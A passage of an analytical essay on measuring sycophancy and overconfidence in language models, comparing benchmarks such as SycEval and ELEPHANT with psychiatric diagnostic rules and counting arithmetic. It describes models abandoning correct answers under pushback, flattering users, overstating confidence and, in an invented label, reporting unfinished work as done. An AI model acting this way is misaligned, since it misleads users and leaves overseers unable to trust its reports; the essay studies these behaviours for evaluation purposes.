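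The survey produced two reliability figures that seem to contradict each other. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, was .184 for a single expert and .960 for the average of the whole panel. Both describe the same ratings. In one expert's ratings, 18.4% of the variation reflects differences between the behaviours, and the other 81.6% reflects that expert's own views and noise. Averaging over 106 experts leaves the first part alone and divides the second by 106:

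0.184 / (0.184 + 0.816/106) ≈ 0.960.

So the high figure means that another panel of 106 similar experts would put the 24 behaviours in almost the same order, not that the experts agree with each other. By the same formula, a panel of ten would reach only about .69, and the team behind a typical benchmark is often no bigger than that. Two teams could each write a sensible definition and still disagree about many transcripts. An average can also describe a view that nobody holds. If half the experts rated a behaviour +3 and the other half −1, the average would be +1, or mildly sycophantic.

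### From prompts to a rate

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change their answers under pressure. They asked the models questions in mathematics and medicine, then had a challenger dispute each answer. The challenges had four strengths, according to *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test. The weakest was a plain contradiction, the next added a claim of expertise, the third added a justification, and the strongest added an invented citation. A grading model marked the answers before and after the challenge as correct or incorrect, and a change in either direction counted as sycophancy. By this measure the models were sycophantic in 58% of cases, and Gemini had the highest rate, 62.5%.

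*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures a kind of sycophancy closer to tact. The researchers gave 11 models requests for everyday advice, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An AI grader marked whether each reply validated the user emotionally, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. The score for each behaviour is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same posts, so zero means the model does it as often as people do. The researchers also took posts about conflicts in which readers had sided with the poster, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties they were in the right in 48% of these pairs. Gemini did so in 15%, and the paper calls it consistently the least sycophantic model.

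Gemini thus came out worst in one study and best in the other. Cheng and colleagues point out the reversal, and Ye and colleagues attribute it to the two tests measuring different kinds of sycophancy. They are right, but another reason is that Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model.

How SycEval adds up its results matters more. It counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as "progressive" sycophancy, and a change from right to wrong as "regressive". Gemini's 62.5% consists of 53.2% progressive changes and 9.3% regressive ones, the lowest regressive rate of the three models. Had Fanous and colleagues ranked the models only on harmful changes, Gemini would have come out best in both studies. In their survey, Ye and colleagues scored a switch from an incorrect to a correct position as the opposite of sycophancy.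 *FIGS* also objects to grouping warranted and unwarranted changes under one label, and adds that a model could keep a correct answer, praise the user excessively and still pass SycEval.

Progressive changes, in which a model moves from a wrong answer to the right one, arguably should count as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) runs its own version of SycEval in which a language model writes the challenges, and even those that push towards the right answer rely on fabricated support. A model that accepts one has changed to the right answer for a bad reason. But a model that starts with more wrong answers has more chances to be corrected, so the total partly reflects how hard it found the questions.

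"Least sycophantic" also needs qualifying. Gemini scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on seven of ELEPHANT's 11 measures, but on requests for advice it validated users 52 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 29 points for Qwen, a Chinese open model. Newer versions may also behave differently. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested more recent models on personal and workplace conflicts and found Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. To compare two tests properly, researchers should run both on the same models, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* does with SycEval and two other benchmarks.

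Even one definition applied to one developer's models can give very different rates, depending on the conversations. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Ye and colleagues report that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. With a cut-off of 20%, the symptom would be absent in the full sample but present in the conversations about relationships. A tester therefore has to say which conversations the rate is meant to describe, and prompts chosen for convenience rarely match what users ask.

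A rate also doesn't measure how severe each instance is. ELEPHANT gives every reply a yes or no, so "that sounds hard" and three paragraphs of adoration can count the same. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) has raters grade a chatbot on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When three AI models used the scale, they gave a highly sycophantic bot averages of 4.7 to 4.9 and a less sycophantic one 2.3 to 2.8. Grading records these differences in intensity, but anyone who wants to mark the symptom as present or absent must still choose a cutoff score.

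### Overconfidence and its direction

Overconfidence ought to be easier, since the standard is hardly in dispute: a model that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. The tester needs questions with known answers and a confidence figure for each reply. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

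ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Consider three invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence and results | ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% on all 100; 70 right | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Y | 50% on all 100; 70 right | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Z | 90% on 50, with 35 right; 50% on 50, with 35 right | 0.20 | 0 |

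X is overconfident and Y is underconfident, but they have the same ECE, so a tester who recorded "overconfidence" whenever ECE passed 0.15 would be wrong about Y. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed difference, shown in the last column, which separates X from Y. The signed difference doesn't reveal the problem with Z, which is right equally often whether its stated confidence is 90% or 50%, making that confidence useless. To tell all three apart, a tester needs both ECE and the signed difference or, better still, the bins.

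*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows the calculation on real data. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of settling each one, then spent about three weeks on them. An audit left 87 problems, of which the model solved nine.

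| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | .525 | .048 | .477 |
| 60–69% | 19 | .621 | .053 | .568 |
| 70–79% | 17 | .724 | .176 | .548 |
| 80–89% | 8 | .825 | .375 | .450 |
| 90–99% | 1 | .900 | .000 | .900 |

Weighting each band's gap by its number of problems gives an ECE of .513 across the 87 problems. Because the model was overconfident in every band, this equals, apart from rounding, the difference between its average stated chance of success (62%) and the share of problems it solved (10%). Its estimates could still help a mathematician decide which problems to try first, because in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model picked problems it rated as likely successes, and this favours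 problems whose chances it overestimated. The design also left out every problem the model rated below 50%, where it might have been underconfident.

The choice of questions can even change the result from overconfidence to underconfidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, which on average stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, but nearly all were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence.

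To vary difficulty without changing the task, Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers could calculate the true chance from official life tables. When the margin was one year, the models put their chance of success at 34%, but it was actually less than 10%. With wider margins, they tended to become underconfident. An evaluator can therefore find overconfidence, or avoid finding it, by choosing the margin.

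Measurements of newer models show large differences between them. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. The figures from Sánchez are for the easier condition, in which the folder held only relevant files.

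| Model | Task | Correct | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | 76% | ECE .07, underconfident |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ConfidenceBench | 55% | ECE .34, overconfident |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | 89% | Stated about 92% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Financial documents | 83% | Stated about 98% |

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of .12 or .13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on proof tasks, and .27 for Gemini 3. Overconfidence is not universal among recent models, which supports using it as a symptom.

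Scoring errors can make a justifiably confident model look overconfident. Sánchez found that the automatic grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the harder condition, where the folder also held irrelevant files, 72% of answers marked wrong came with stated confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional rescoring, that share fell to about half.

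### Three kinds of confidence

All these figures rest on stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its prose can sound more or less sure. These three signals can differ. Suppose a model gives option B a token probability of 70%, reports 95% confidence, and writes that the answer is clearly B. If it is right on 75% of such questions, its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high, its token probability is 5 points too low, and its tone will mislead most readers.

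Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of a model's confidence in seven languages: token probabilities, the number the model states, its hedging language, and how often it repeats its answer when asked many times. To score the hedging language, they had native speakers rate how confident a model seemed when it used various hedges. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedging language and, last, stated numbers. This makes testing harder, because companies often withhold the token probabilities of their best models and the stated number is the easiest measure to get.

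Users encounter tone directly, but it is the hardest of these to score. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses an AI grader to rate assertiveness from 0 to 1. The grader's instructions say that "likely" is more assertive than "probable", though many English speakers would struggle to tell them apart. The paper also found that the same hedge can accompany quite different levels of internal confidence in different sets of questions. Readers also interpret hedges differently. In the study by Terranova and colleagues, Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into low-certainty phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

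Researchers also disagree about how training affects stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions often claim more confidence and are worse calibrated. Terranova and colleagues found that such training improved the calibration of stated confidence but harmed that of token probabilities. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict. A checklist item labelled only "overconfidence" doesn't specify which kind of confidence the tester measured, and whether a model meets it may depend on that.

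### What a cut-off costs

Suppose a tester has settled the definition, prompts and scoring, and marks sycophancy as "present" if a model shows it in at least 20% of answers. The model's true rate, meaning its rate over an endless supply of similar prompts, is 24%, so the correct mark is "present".

From 100 independent prompts, the tester can expect an average of 24 sycophantic answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.24 × 0.76), or about 4.3. In about one run in seven, the count is 19 or fewer and the tester marks the symptom absent. The next table gives the chance of that mark for this model and for two others closer to the threshold.

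| Prompts | True rate 24% | True rate 21% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 36% | 46% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 29% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 21% | 49% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.7% | almost 50% |

The first model needs far fewer prompts than the second for a reliable mark. To bring the chance of a wrong mark down to 5%, a tester needs roughly 2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − c)² prompts, where p is the true rate and c the cut-off. That comes to about 300 prompts at a true rate of 24% and about 4,500 at 21%. If the true rate is exactly at the 20% cut-off, no number of prompts is enough. Extra prompts bring the measured rate closer to 20%, but it still falls just below about half the time. Two careful laboratories could therefore keep disagreeing about such a model indefinitely, even with almost identical measurements.

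These calculations assume that prompts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Sánchez, for example, planned to collect 123 answers per model in each condition by asking 41 questions three times each. If a tester writes 20 scenarios, words each in five ways, and gets answers with a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the 100 prompts provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The model with a true rate of 24% then goes unlabelled in more than a quarter of runs.

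Another problem with calibration error is that it ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 80% confidence will get eight right on average, but often seven or nine, and the expected gap in that bin is almost 0.10. With 100 answers, the expected gap shrinks to about 0.03. A tester who sets a cut-off of 0.10 and has only a few answers in each bin will therefore find miscalibration in perfectly calibrated models.

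One remedy is to allow a third mark, "undetermined", for when the margin of error includes the cut-off. The St. Louis psychiatrists similarly let themselves call a patient "undiagnosed". If 24 of 100 answers are sycophantic, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 33%, so a tester would mark the symptom "undetermined" if the cut-off fell in that range. Other results are clearer, such as the interval of 5.5% to 18.5% that Khaitan and colleagues give for the share of conjectures their model could solve, which is far below the 62% it predicted.

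### What should replace duration and impairment?

The DSM's two-week rule for depression screens out passing moods, and its requirement of distress or impairment screens out people who have the symptoms but are managing well.

A minimum duration in days or weeks is a poor criterion for model behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so a two-week rule would have excluded the best-known case of sycophancy. A model with fixed weights also doesn't change from week to week as a person does. A tester needs to rule out a fluke of one topic or phrasing, so the criterion should require the behaviour to appear across several unrelated kinds of conversation and in repeated runs. Conversation length needs a separate check, because a test that stops after one reply would miss the effect of a user pushing back. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic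 in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

Impairment is harder to replace. The obvious candidate is harm to users, for which there is some evidence. Ye and colleagues review experiments in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and left novices worse at solving problems. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which validation made people less willing to take responsibility and apologise. But each experiment covers particular behaviours and tasks. The finding about novices, for example, comes from technical problem-solving and may not apply to someone asking about a quarrel with a sister.

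Legislators have already proposed an impairment test. A California bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119, defines a chatbot as excessively sycophantic if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Other bills in California and New York use similar language. Ye and colleagues object that nobody can apply this definition without knowing which behaviours cause the impairment, and the bills don't specify them. An impairment test also risks being circular, because if harm is part of what makes a behaviour a symptom, the symptom will be associated with harm by definition.

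The DSM mostly avoids this for depression by applying the impairment requirement to the whole episode. Ben's fatigue counts as fatigue whether or not he loses his job over it. Testers could likewise record how often a behaviour occurs, measure harm separately, and require harm only when applying the label. Harm, unlike a rate, also depends on scale and setting. Over a million conversations, a model that gives way on drug doses 2% of the time would give 20,000 people bad information, while one that praises weak poems at the same rate would trouble almost nobody, so a single cut-off for both makes little sense.

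### Who decides what rate is acceptable?

Overconfidence has a clear ideal, although how much error to tolerate is a matter of judgement. Sycophancy has no clear ideal because some of the behaviours on the list are good in moderation. A bereaved user needs sympathy, and DSA-1 includes an Empathy Deficit Disorder for models that fail to give it. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warmer also makes them more sycophantic, so a developer who pushes the rate of validation towards zero might cure sycophancy but cause Empathy Deficit Disorder.

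ELEPHANT mainly uses human behaviour as its standard, and a different standard would change the results substantially. In replies to requests for advice, people validated the user 22% of the time, avoided direct guidance 21% of the time and accepted the user's framing 60% of the time. Under a flat cut-off of 20%, human advisers would have all three symptoms. The models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time, which is 28 points too high by the human standard and 88 points too high if the right rate is zero. Where Cheng and colleagues had no human replies, they counted accepting assumptions against a model only if it did so more than half the time. They leave the choice of baseline to the reader, and acknowledge that Reddit's judgements reflect Western and especially American norms.

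According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI treats sycophancy mainly as a failure to give accurate information, and Anthropic treats it as a flaw in the character of a trusted adviser. Neither company clearly addresses implicit sycophancy. Developers also have a commercial interest in where the cut-off is set, since three-quarters of the surveyed experts think users prefer sycophantic replies. This makes users' preferences a doubtful guide, and a panel of experts would have to be large to give a stable verdict. Whoever sets the cut-off should at least publish it, with the baseline and the kind of conversation it applies to, before seeing any results. Otherwise a tester could choose a cut-off that favours a particular model.

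## The counting rule and the different profiles it admits

A k-of-n rule gives the same label to every combination of at least k behaviours. The number of such combinations is the number with exactly k behaviours, plus the number with exactly k + 1, and so on up to all n:

S(n, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n),

where C(n, i) = n! / (i!(n − i)!) is the number of ways to choose i items from n.

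For depression, the sum is 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256. Combinations with neither core symptom don't qualify. There are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of these, each with at least five of the other seven symptoms, which leaves 227.

The subtraction that showed Anna and Ben must share a symptom works for any list. Two cases with k symptoms each must share at least 2k − n of them, or none if that number is negative:

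fewest shared symptoms = max(0, 2k − n).

The next table applies both calculations to several diagnoses. The counts for the first four appear in *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020), a review of how different sciences measure variety.

| Diagnosis | Symptoms required | Qualifying combinations | Fewest shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 5 of 9, including a core symptom | 227 | 1 |
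| Borderline personality disorder | 5 of 9 | 256 | 1 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 3 of 6 | 42 | 0 |
| Catatonia | 3 of 12 | 4,017 | 0 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), DSM-5 | 6 of 20, spread over four groups | 636,120 | 0 |
| PTSD, ICD-11 | 3 of 6, one from each of three pairs | 27 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the number of combinations is a poor guide to how much patients' symptoms overlap. *A psychometric assessment of Disturbances in Self-Organization symptom indicators* contrasts the DSM's PTSD list with the much shorter one in the ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual. The ICD-11 list allows 27 combinations, compared with the DSM's 636,120, yet two patients can still qualify without sharing a listed symptom.

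### Where 636,120 comes from

DSM-5 sorts the symptoms of PTSD into four groups. According to *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD*, a patient needs at least one symptom of re-experiencing the event, one of avoidance, two changes in thinking and mood, and two changes in arousal. The groups contain five, two, seven and six symptoms. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to have at least one of the five symptoms in the first group, and by the same method there are 3, 120 and 57 ways to satisfy the other groups. In total, 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120 combinations of symptoms meet these requirements.

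DSM-5 allows 636,120 combinations of symptoms that qualify for a PTSD diagnosis, while DSM-IV allowed 79,794. *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* argues that this eightfold increase makes the diagnosis more amorphous. However, DSM-5 lists 20 symptoms and DSM-IV listed 17, and adding three symptoms multiplies the number of conceivable combinations by eight. The share of those combinations that qualify is 61% under both editions, so the rule became longer without becoming much more permissive.

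The count also depends on what we treat as one symptom. Researchers who split criteria such as "insomnia or hypersomnia" in two get far more than 227 combinations from the same definition of depression. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) cites 10,377, and Dalgleish and colleagues cite 16,400.

### How much real patients differ

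*Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015) counted the symptom combinations that patients actually had. In data from STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression, it found 1,030 profiles among 3,703 outpatients. The most common profile occurred in only 1.8% of patients. Almost half the profiles (501) belonged to one patient each, and these patients made up less than 14% of the sample.

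The study could find more than 227 profiles because its data separated the opposite forms of three of the nine symptoms, making twelve symptoms and 4,096 (2¹²) possible profiles. Some of the profiles it found probably also fell short of the diagnostic rule. The trial admitted patients using a separate checklist, and when Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues applied the rule to one of the trial's symptom questionnaires, only 2,496 of 3,717 patients met it.

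Patients with the same diagnosis could still resemble each other more than they resemble other patients. Newson, Pastukh and Thiagarajan (2021), in *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, tested this using 107,349 adults' answers to an online questionnaire covering 47 symptoms. They identified respondents whose answers matched the criteria for each of ten disorders, then calculated the percentage of the 47 symptoms on which each pair of people differed. In randomly chosen groups of people with at least one of the ten disorders, the average was 40.5%. Among people with the same disorder, it ranged from 37.9% for PTSD to 44.9% for autism. People who met the criteria for depression differed on 41.3%, making them slightly less alike than the random groups.

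This result is striking, but the comparison covered all 47 symptoms, and only 18 of them correspond to the depression criteria. Including the other 29 makes it harder to find similarity among people with the diagnosis. People in the random groups also shared some diagnoses, since 63% of those with any disorder had more than one. The respondents had chosen to take an online test, and nobody interviewed them or checked how long their symptoms had lasted. The study is good evidence that we can infer little about a person's whole range of symptoms from a diagnosis. It doesn't show that depressed people are no more alike than others on the symptoms of depression, which would be almost impossible because the rule selects people who have those symptoms.

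### An invented label for AI models

Suppose the label "excessive accommodation" applied to models that put smooth conversation ahead of accuracy. A model would receive the label if it showed at least four of eight behaviours, each marked present or absent against a published cut-off. The two models below are also hypothetical.

| Behaviour | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | yes | no |
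| Gives unwarranted praise | yes | no |
| Accepts a false premise | yes | no |
| Omits needed criticism | yes | no |
| Overstates confidence | no | yes |
| Fails to ask when a request is ambiguous | no | yes |
| Reports unfinished work as done | no | yes |
| Mirrors the user's certainty | no | yes |

The rule admits 70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 163 of the 256 possible combinations. Two labelled models can each show four of the eight behaviours and have none in common, as is the case with A and B. Someone choosing a model to review manuscripts would want to avoid A, while B might do that job well. B is more alarming than A as an agent working unattended on a company's accounts, but the label doesn't distinguish between them.

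A and B are an extreme pair, though. If all 163 combinations were equally common, two labelled models would share about three behaviours on average, and fewer than three pairs in a thousand would share none. The rule also gives no label to some models that most people would worry about, such as one with three of these behaviours and three from each of several other lists. Similarly, in the survey by Newson and colleagues, 59% of the people with five or more serious symptoms met the criteria for none of the ten disorders.

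### Could one fix suit both models?

Perhaps Model A learned to agree because the people who rated its answers liked agreement. Its developer could reward it for keeping correct answers when users object. Model B might have learned to claim success because its training rewarded reports of finished work without checking the work. Its developer would need to check the files before rewarding those reports. Neither remedy has an obvious effect on the other model.

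Evidence from depression supports this worry. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) reviews studies in which individual symptoms had different causes. After a romantic breakup, people mainly had low mood and guilt, whereas chronic stress went with fatigue and sleeping too much. The review also points out that antidepressants can disturb sleep and appetite, which are themselves criteria for depression, so a patient's mood may improve while the symptom count stays the same. A developer could run into the same problem when training Model A to be less deferential. If the model stopped praising bad work but began to overstate its confidence, its count of behaviours would still be four.

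But different symptoms can respond to the same treatment. Dalgleish and colleagues point out that most mental health treatments, including common antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, seem to work across many diagnoses. A and B could also share a cause. For example, raters who judge answers at a glance may prefer agreement, confidence and the appearance of finished work, and more careful rating might then reduce all eight behaviours. Conversely, Fried (2026), in *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, thinks it plausible that two groups of people with very similar symptoms need different treatments.

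The lack of overlap between A and B doesn't show whether the same fix would work on both. To find out, a developer would have to try it on both and report the change in each behaviour separately. The label would add very little, because the developer would need to know the individual behaviours to choose the fix and to see whether it worked.

### Why raw counts mislead

The figures of 227 and 636,120 count every combination equally, however rare. Nunes and colleagues imagine that 99.999% of depressed patients have one combination and the rest are spread over the other 226. The count would still be 227, although almost all the patients would have the same symptoms. They also re-examined two published samples of depressed patients. Half of the patients in the combined sample had one of the most common 7.1% of combinations (roughly 15 combinations).

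*Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* (Spiller, Duek and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in four datasets totalling 155,474 people. Because symptoms are related, some combinations are much more likely than others. According to *The many faces of mental disorders*, the National Elf Service's commentary on the study, the ten most common combinations accounted for 55% of people with depression, 70% with PTSD, 85% with generalized anxiety and 91% with probable schizophrenia.

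The figure for depression is hard to reconcile with STAR*D, where the most common profile covered 1.8% of patients, so the ten most common can't have covered more than 18%. Part of the reason is probably that Spiller and colleagues used nine symptoms, while the STAR*D analysis split some of them. The samples also differed, and most of Spiller's data came from American military veterans. Anyone who reports how varied a group is should therefore also report how finely they divided the symptoms.

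A better summary than the raw count is the effective number of profiles. If pᵢ is the share of cases with profile i, one version is

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

Suppose 80 of 100 labelled models have the same profile and each of the other 20 has its own. There are 21 profiles, but the effective number is 1 / (0.8² + 20 × 0.01²), or about 1.6. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two cases drawn at random have the same profile. The Gini–Simpson index is one minus that sum, which is the chance that their profiles differ. Nunes and colleagues quote an index of 0.96 for depression in an American survey that found 137 combinations. That corresponds to an effective number of about 25, far below 227 but still a lot for one diagnosis.

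Under the effective number, two patients who differ on one symptom count as no more alike than Anna and Ben, who differ on eight. Buss, Watts and Lorenzo-Luaces (2023), in *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*, recommend measuring the distance between profiles instead. The Hamming distance is the number of symptoms that only one of the two people has. In the combined sample that Nunes and colleagues analysed, the average was about three out of nine. If all 227 combinations were equally common, it would be 4.1, so real patients are more alike than the rule requires, by about one symptom.

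The distance between two models depends on whether it counts behaviours that both lack. Suppose one model's only behaviour from the list of eight is unwarranted praise and another's is overconfidence. By Hamming distance they differ on two behaviours out of eight, so they look 75% alike, because both lack the other six. The Jaccard distance ignores behaviours that neither model has. It is one minus the fraction of the remaining behaviours that both models have. Here they share none, so the distance is 1 and they look completely different. The Jaccard distance seems fairer when most behaviours on a long list are rare, but it can give odd results. When Nunes and colleagues merged their two samples, the average Jaccard distance was lower than in one of the samples alone, as if adding a different group of patients had reduced the variety.

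All these measures start from yes-or-no marks, which can exaggerate differences. With a cut-off of 20%, a model that shows all eight behaviours 19% of the time is marked as having none of them, while a model that shows four of them 21% of the time and never shows the rest gets the label. In the survey by Newson and colleagues, lowering the cut-off for every symptom by one point on a nine-point scale raised the share of people with at least one disorder from 12.3% to 25.8%. The Manhattan distance needs no cut-off because it adds up the differences in severity on each item, and for AI models it could use the measured rates directly.

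These corrections answer the most dramatic version of the complaint about heterogeneity, but the problem remains, because 45% of the depressed people in Spiller and colleagues' data had a combination outside the ten most common. Fried argues that we should expect such variation. Giraffes also differ from each other, yet they form a useful category because some of their features make others more likely. For example, a very long neck needs a very strong heart. If mental disorders are loose clusters of this kind, patients with the same diagnosis will always differ in important ways. This defence works only if the features occur together, and nobody has yet shown that the eight behaviours do.

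### Changing the rule

A committee that disliked the results of "any four of eight" could change the rule in several ways. The table shows how many combinations each version would admit and what would happen to Models A and B.

| Rule | Qualifying combinations | Fewest shared behaviours | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four | 163 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Any five | 93 | 2 | no | no |
| Four, including dropping correct answers | 99 | 1 | yes | no |
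| Four, including either dropping correct answers or overstating confidence | 141 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Weighted score of at least 7 out of 13 | 128 | 1 | no | yes |
| At most two differences from a prototype | 37 | 2 | yes | no |

The simplest change is to raise the threshold to five. Any two diagnosed models would then share at least two behaviours, but the rule would miss models with only four, however serious those four are.

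The rule could make **one symptom essential**, for example by requiring every labelled model to drop correct answers under pushback. Users would then know at least one definite thing about any labelled model. But a model with all seven of the other behaviours would no longer qualify, and one wrong mark on the essential behaviour could decide the label. Depression uses a weaker version that requires at least one of two core symptoms. This guarantees no extra overlap, since Anna can have one and Ben the other. The fourth row of the table has the same defect.

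Requiring particular symptoms also does little to make people's other symptoms more alike. In the scheme that Newson and colleagues used, an eating disorder required three particular symptoms, while autism required any three of seven. People with an eating disorder differed from each other on 38.8% of the 47 symptoms, and people with autism on 44.9%. The gap is about three symptoms, the number that the eating-disorder rule fixes. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in many other ways.

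The DSM uses "specifiers", subtypes with extra requirements, to make patients more alike. A patient with melancholic depression must have lost pleasure or stopped responding to good events, and have at least three of six further features. Because those features form another list to choose from, the number of possible combinations rises from 227 to 10,999. In STAR*D, Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found 646 profiles among 1,053 melancholic patients and 891 among 1,443 others, or about 61 and 62 per hundred patients. Buss and colleagues repeated the comparison using distances and added a national survey with 5,749 depressed people, but again found no significant reduction in variety. A committee that divided excessive accommodation into a "flattering type" and an "overclaiming type" should therefore define each by particular behaviours rather than by a second count.

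**Weights.** Equal counting assumes that each symptom matters as much as any other. Fried and Nesse (2014), in *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment*, found large differences. Of the variation in patients' impairment that the symptoms explained, sad mood accounted for 20.9% and sleeping too much for 0.7%. A weighted rule replaces the count with

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ t,

where wᵢ is the weight of behaviour i, t is the threshold, and sᵢ is 1 or 0 as before. In the table, reporting unfinished work as done has a weight of 3. Dropping correct answers, accepting false premises and overstating confidence have 2 each, and the other four have 1. Model A scores 6 and loses the label, while Model B scores 7 and keeps it. A model with just three behaviours can also qualify if they are serious enough, such as false reports of finished work, dropped answers and accepted premises.

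The weights make the rule more sensible only if someone can justify them. I chose these to illustrate the arithmetic, and small changes would reverse the results for A and B. Data on harm could provide better weights, but the right ones vary with the setting. Fried and Nesse found that symptoms affected five areas of patients' lives differently. Unwarranted praise might deserve a high weight in a tutor and almost none in a program that files invoices. But if each use had its own weights, the label would mean something different in each.

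**Matching to a prototype.** A committee could instead describe a typical case and measure how close each model comes to it. If the typical case has all eight behaviours, this is equivalent to counting, because a model with four of them differs from it in the other four. A prototype adds something when it specifies that certain behaviours are absent or gives a typical rate for each. The prototype in the table has six of the behaviours and lacks two, overstating confidence and reporting unfinished work as done. Model A differs from it in two behaviours and Model B in six.

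Clinicians seem to think somewhat like this already. Fried and Nesse describe an experiment in which clinicians judged a depressive symptom more typical if it triggered many others, and were more likely to diagnose depression when such symptoms were present. A prototype can reflect that judgement, and it can grade how closely a model matches without forcing a yes or no. If the committee insists on a cut-off, the results can be strange. A model that shows seven of the eight behaviours, lacking only unwarranted praise, is three differences from the prototype in the table, so it would not get the label.

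Someone also has to decide what the typical case is. Psychiatrists can look for the most common combinations of symptoms among thousands of patients, but a committee on AI models would have far fewer independent cases, because many models share a developer and much of their training. Spiller and colleagues warn that even in psychiatry, findings from patients with common combinations may not apply to the large group with rare ones. Similarly, if developers tested a fix only on models close to the prototype, it might not work on a model like B.

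## Whether the behaviours cluster and whether the labels separate

The invented label "excessive accommodation" applies to models that show at least four of eight behaviours, and the count is informative only if those behaviours tend to occur together. If each behaviour instead appeared independently in 30% of models, about 19% of models would still receive the label by chance, and a developer could infer nothing from the label beyond the behaviours already counted.

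### Why symptoms occur together

A streptococcal infection causes a sore throat, a fever and swollen glands. Paracetamol brings down the fever but leaves the glands swollen, while an antibiotic clears up all three because it kills the bacteria that cause them.

Denny Borsboom, a psychologist in Amsterdam, proposed a network theory of mental disorders, in which the symptoms cause one another. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which Borsboom co-wrote, gives the example of a person who feels guilty after being criticised. Guilt lowers her mood, low mood makes her feel hopeless, and hopelessness deepens the guilt. This loop can continue long after the criticism stops. If a therapist relieves the guilt, the other symptoms should fade too.

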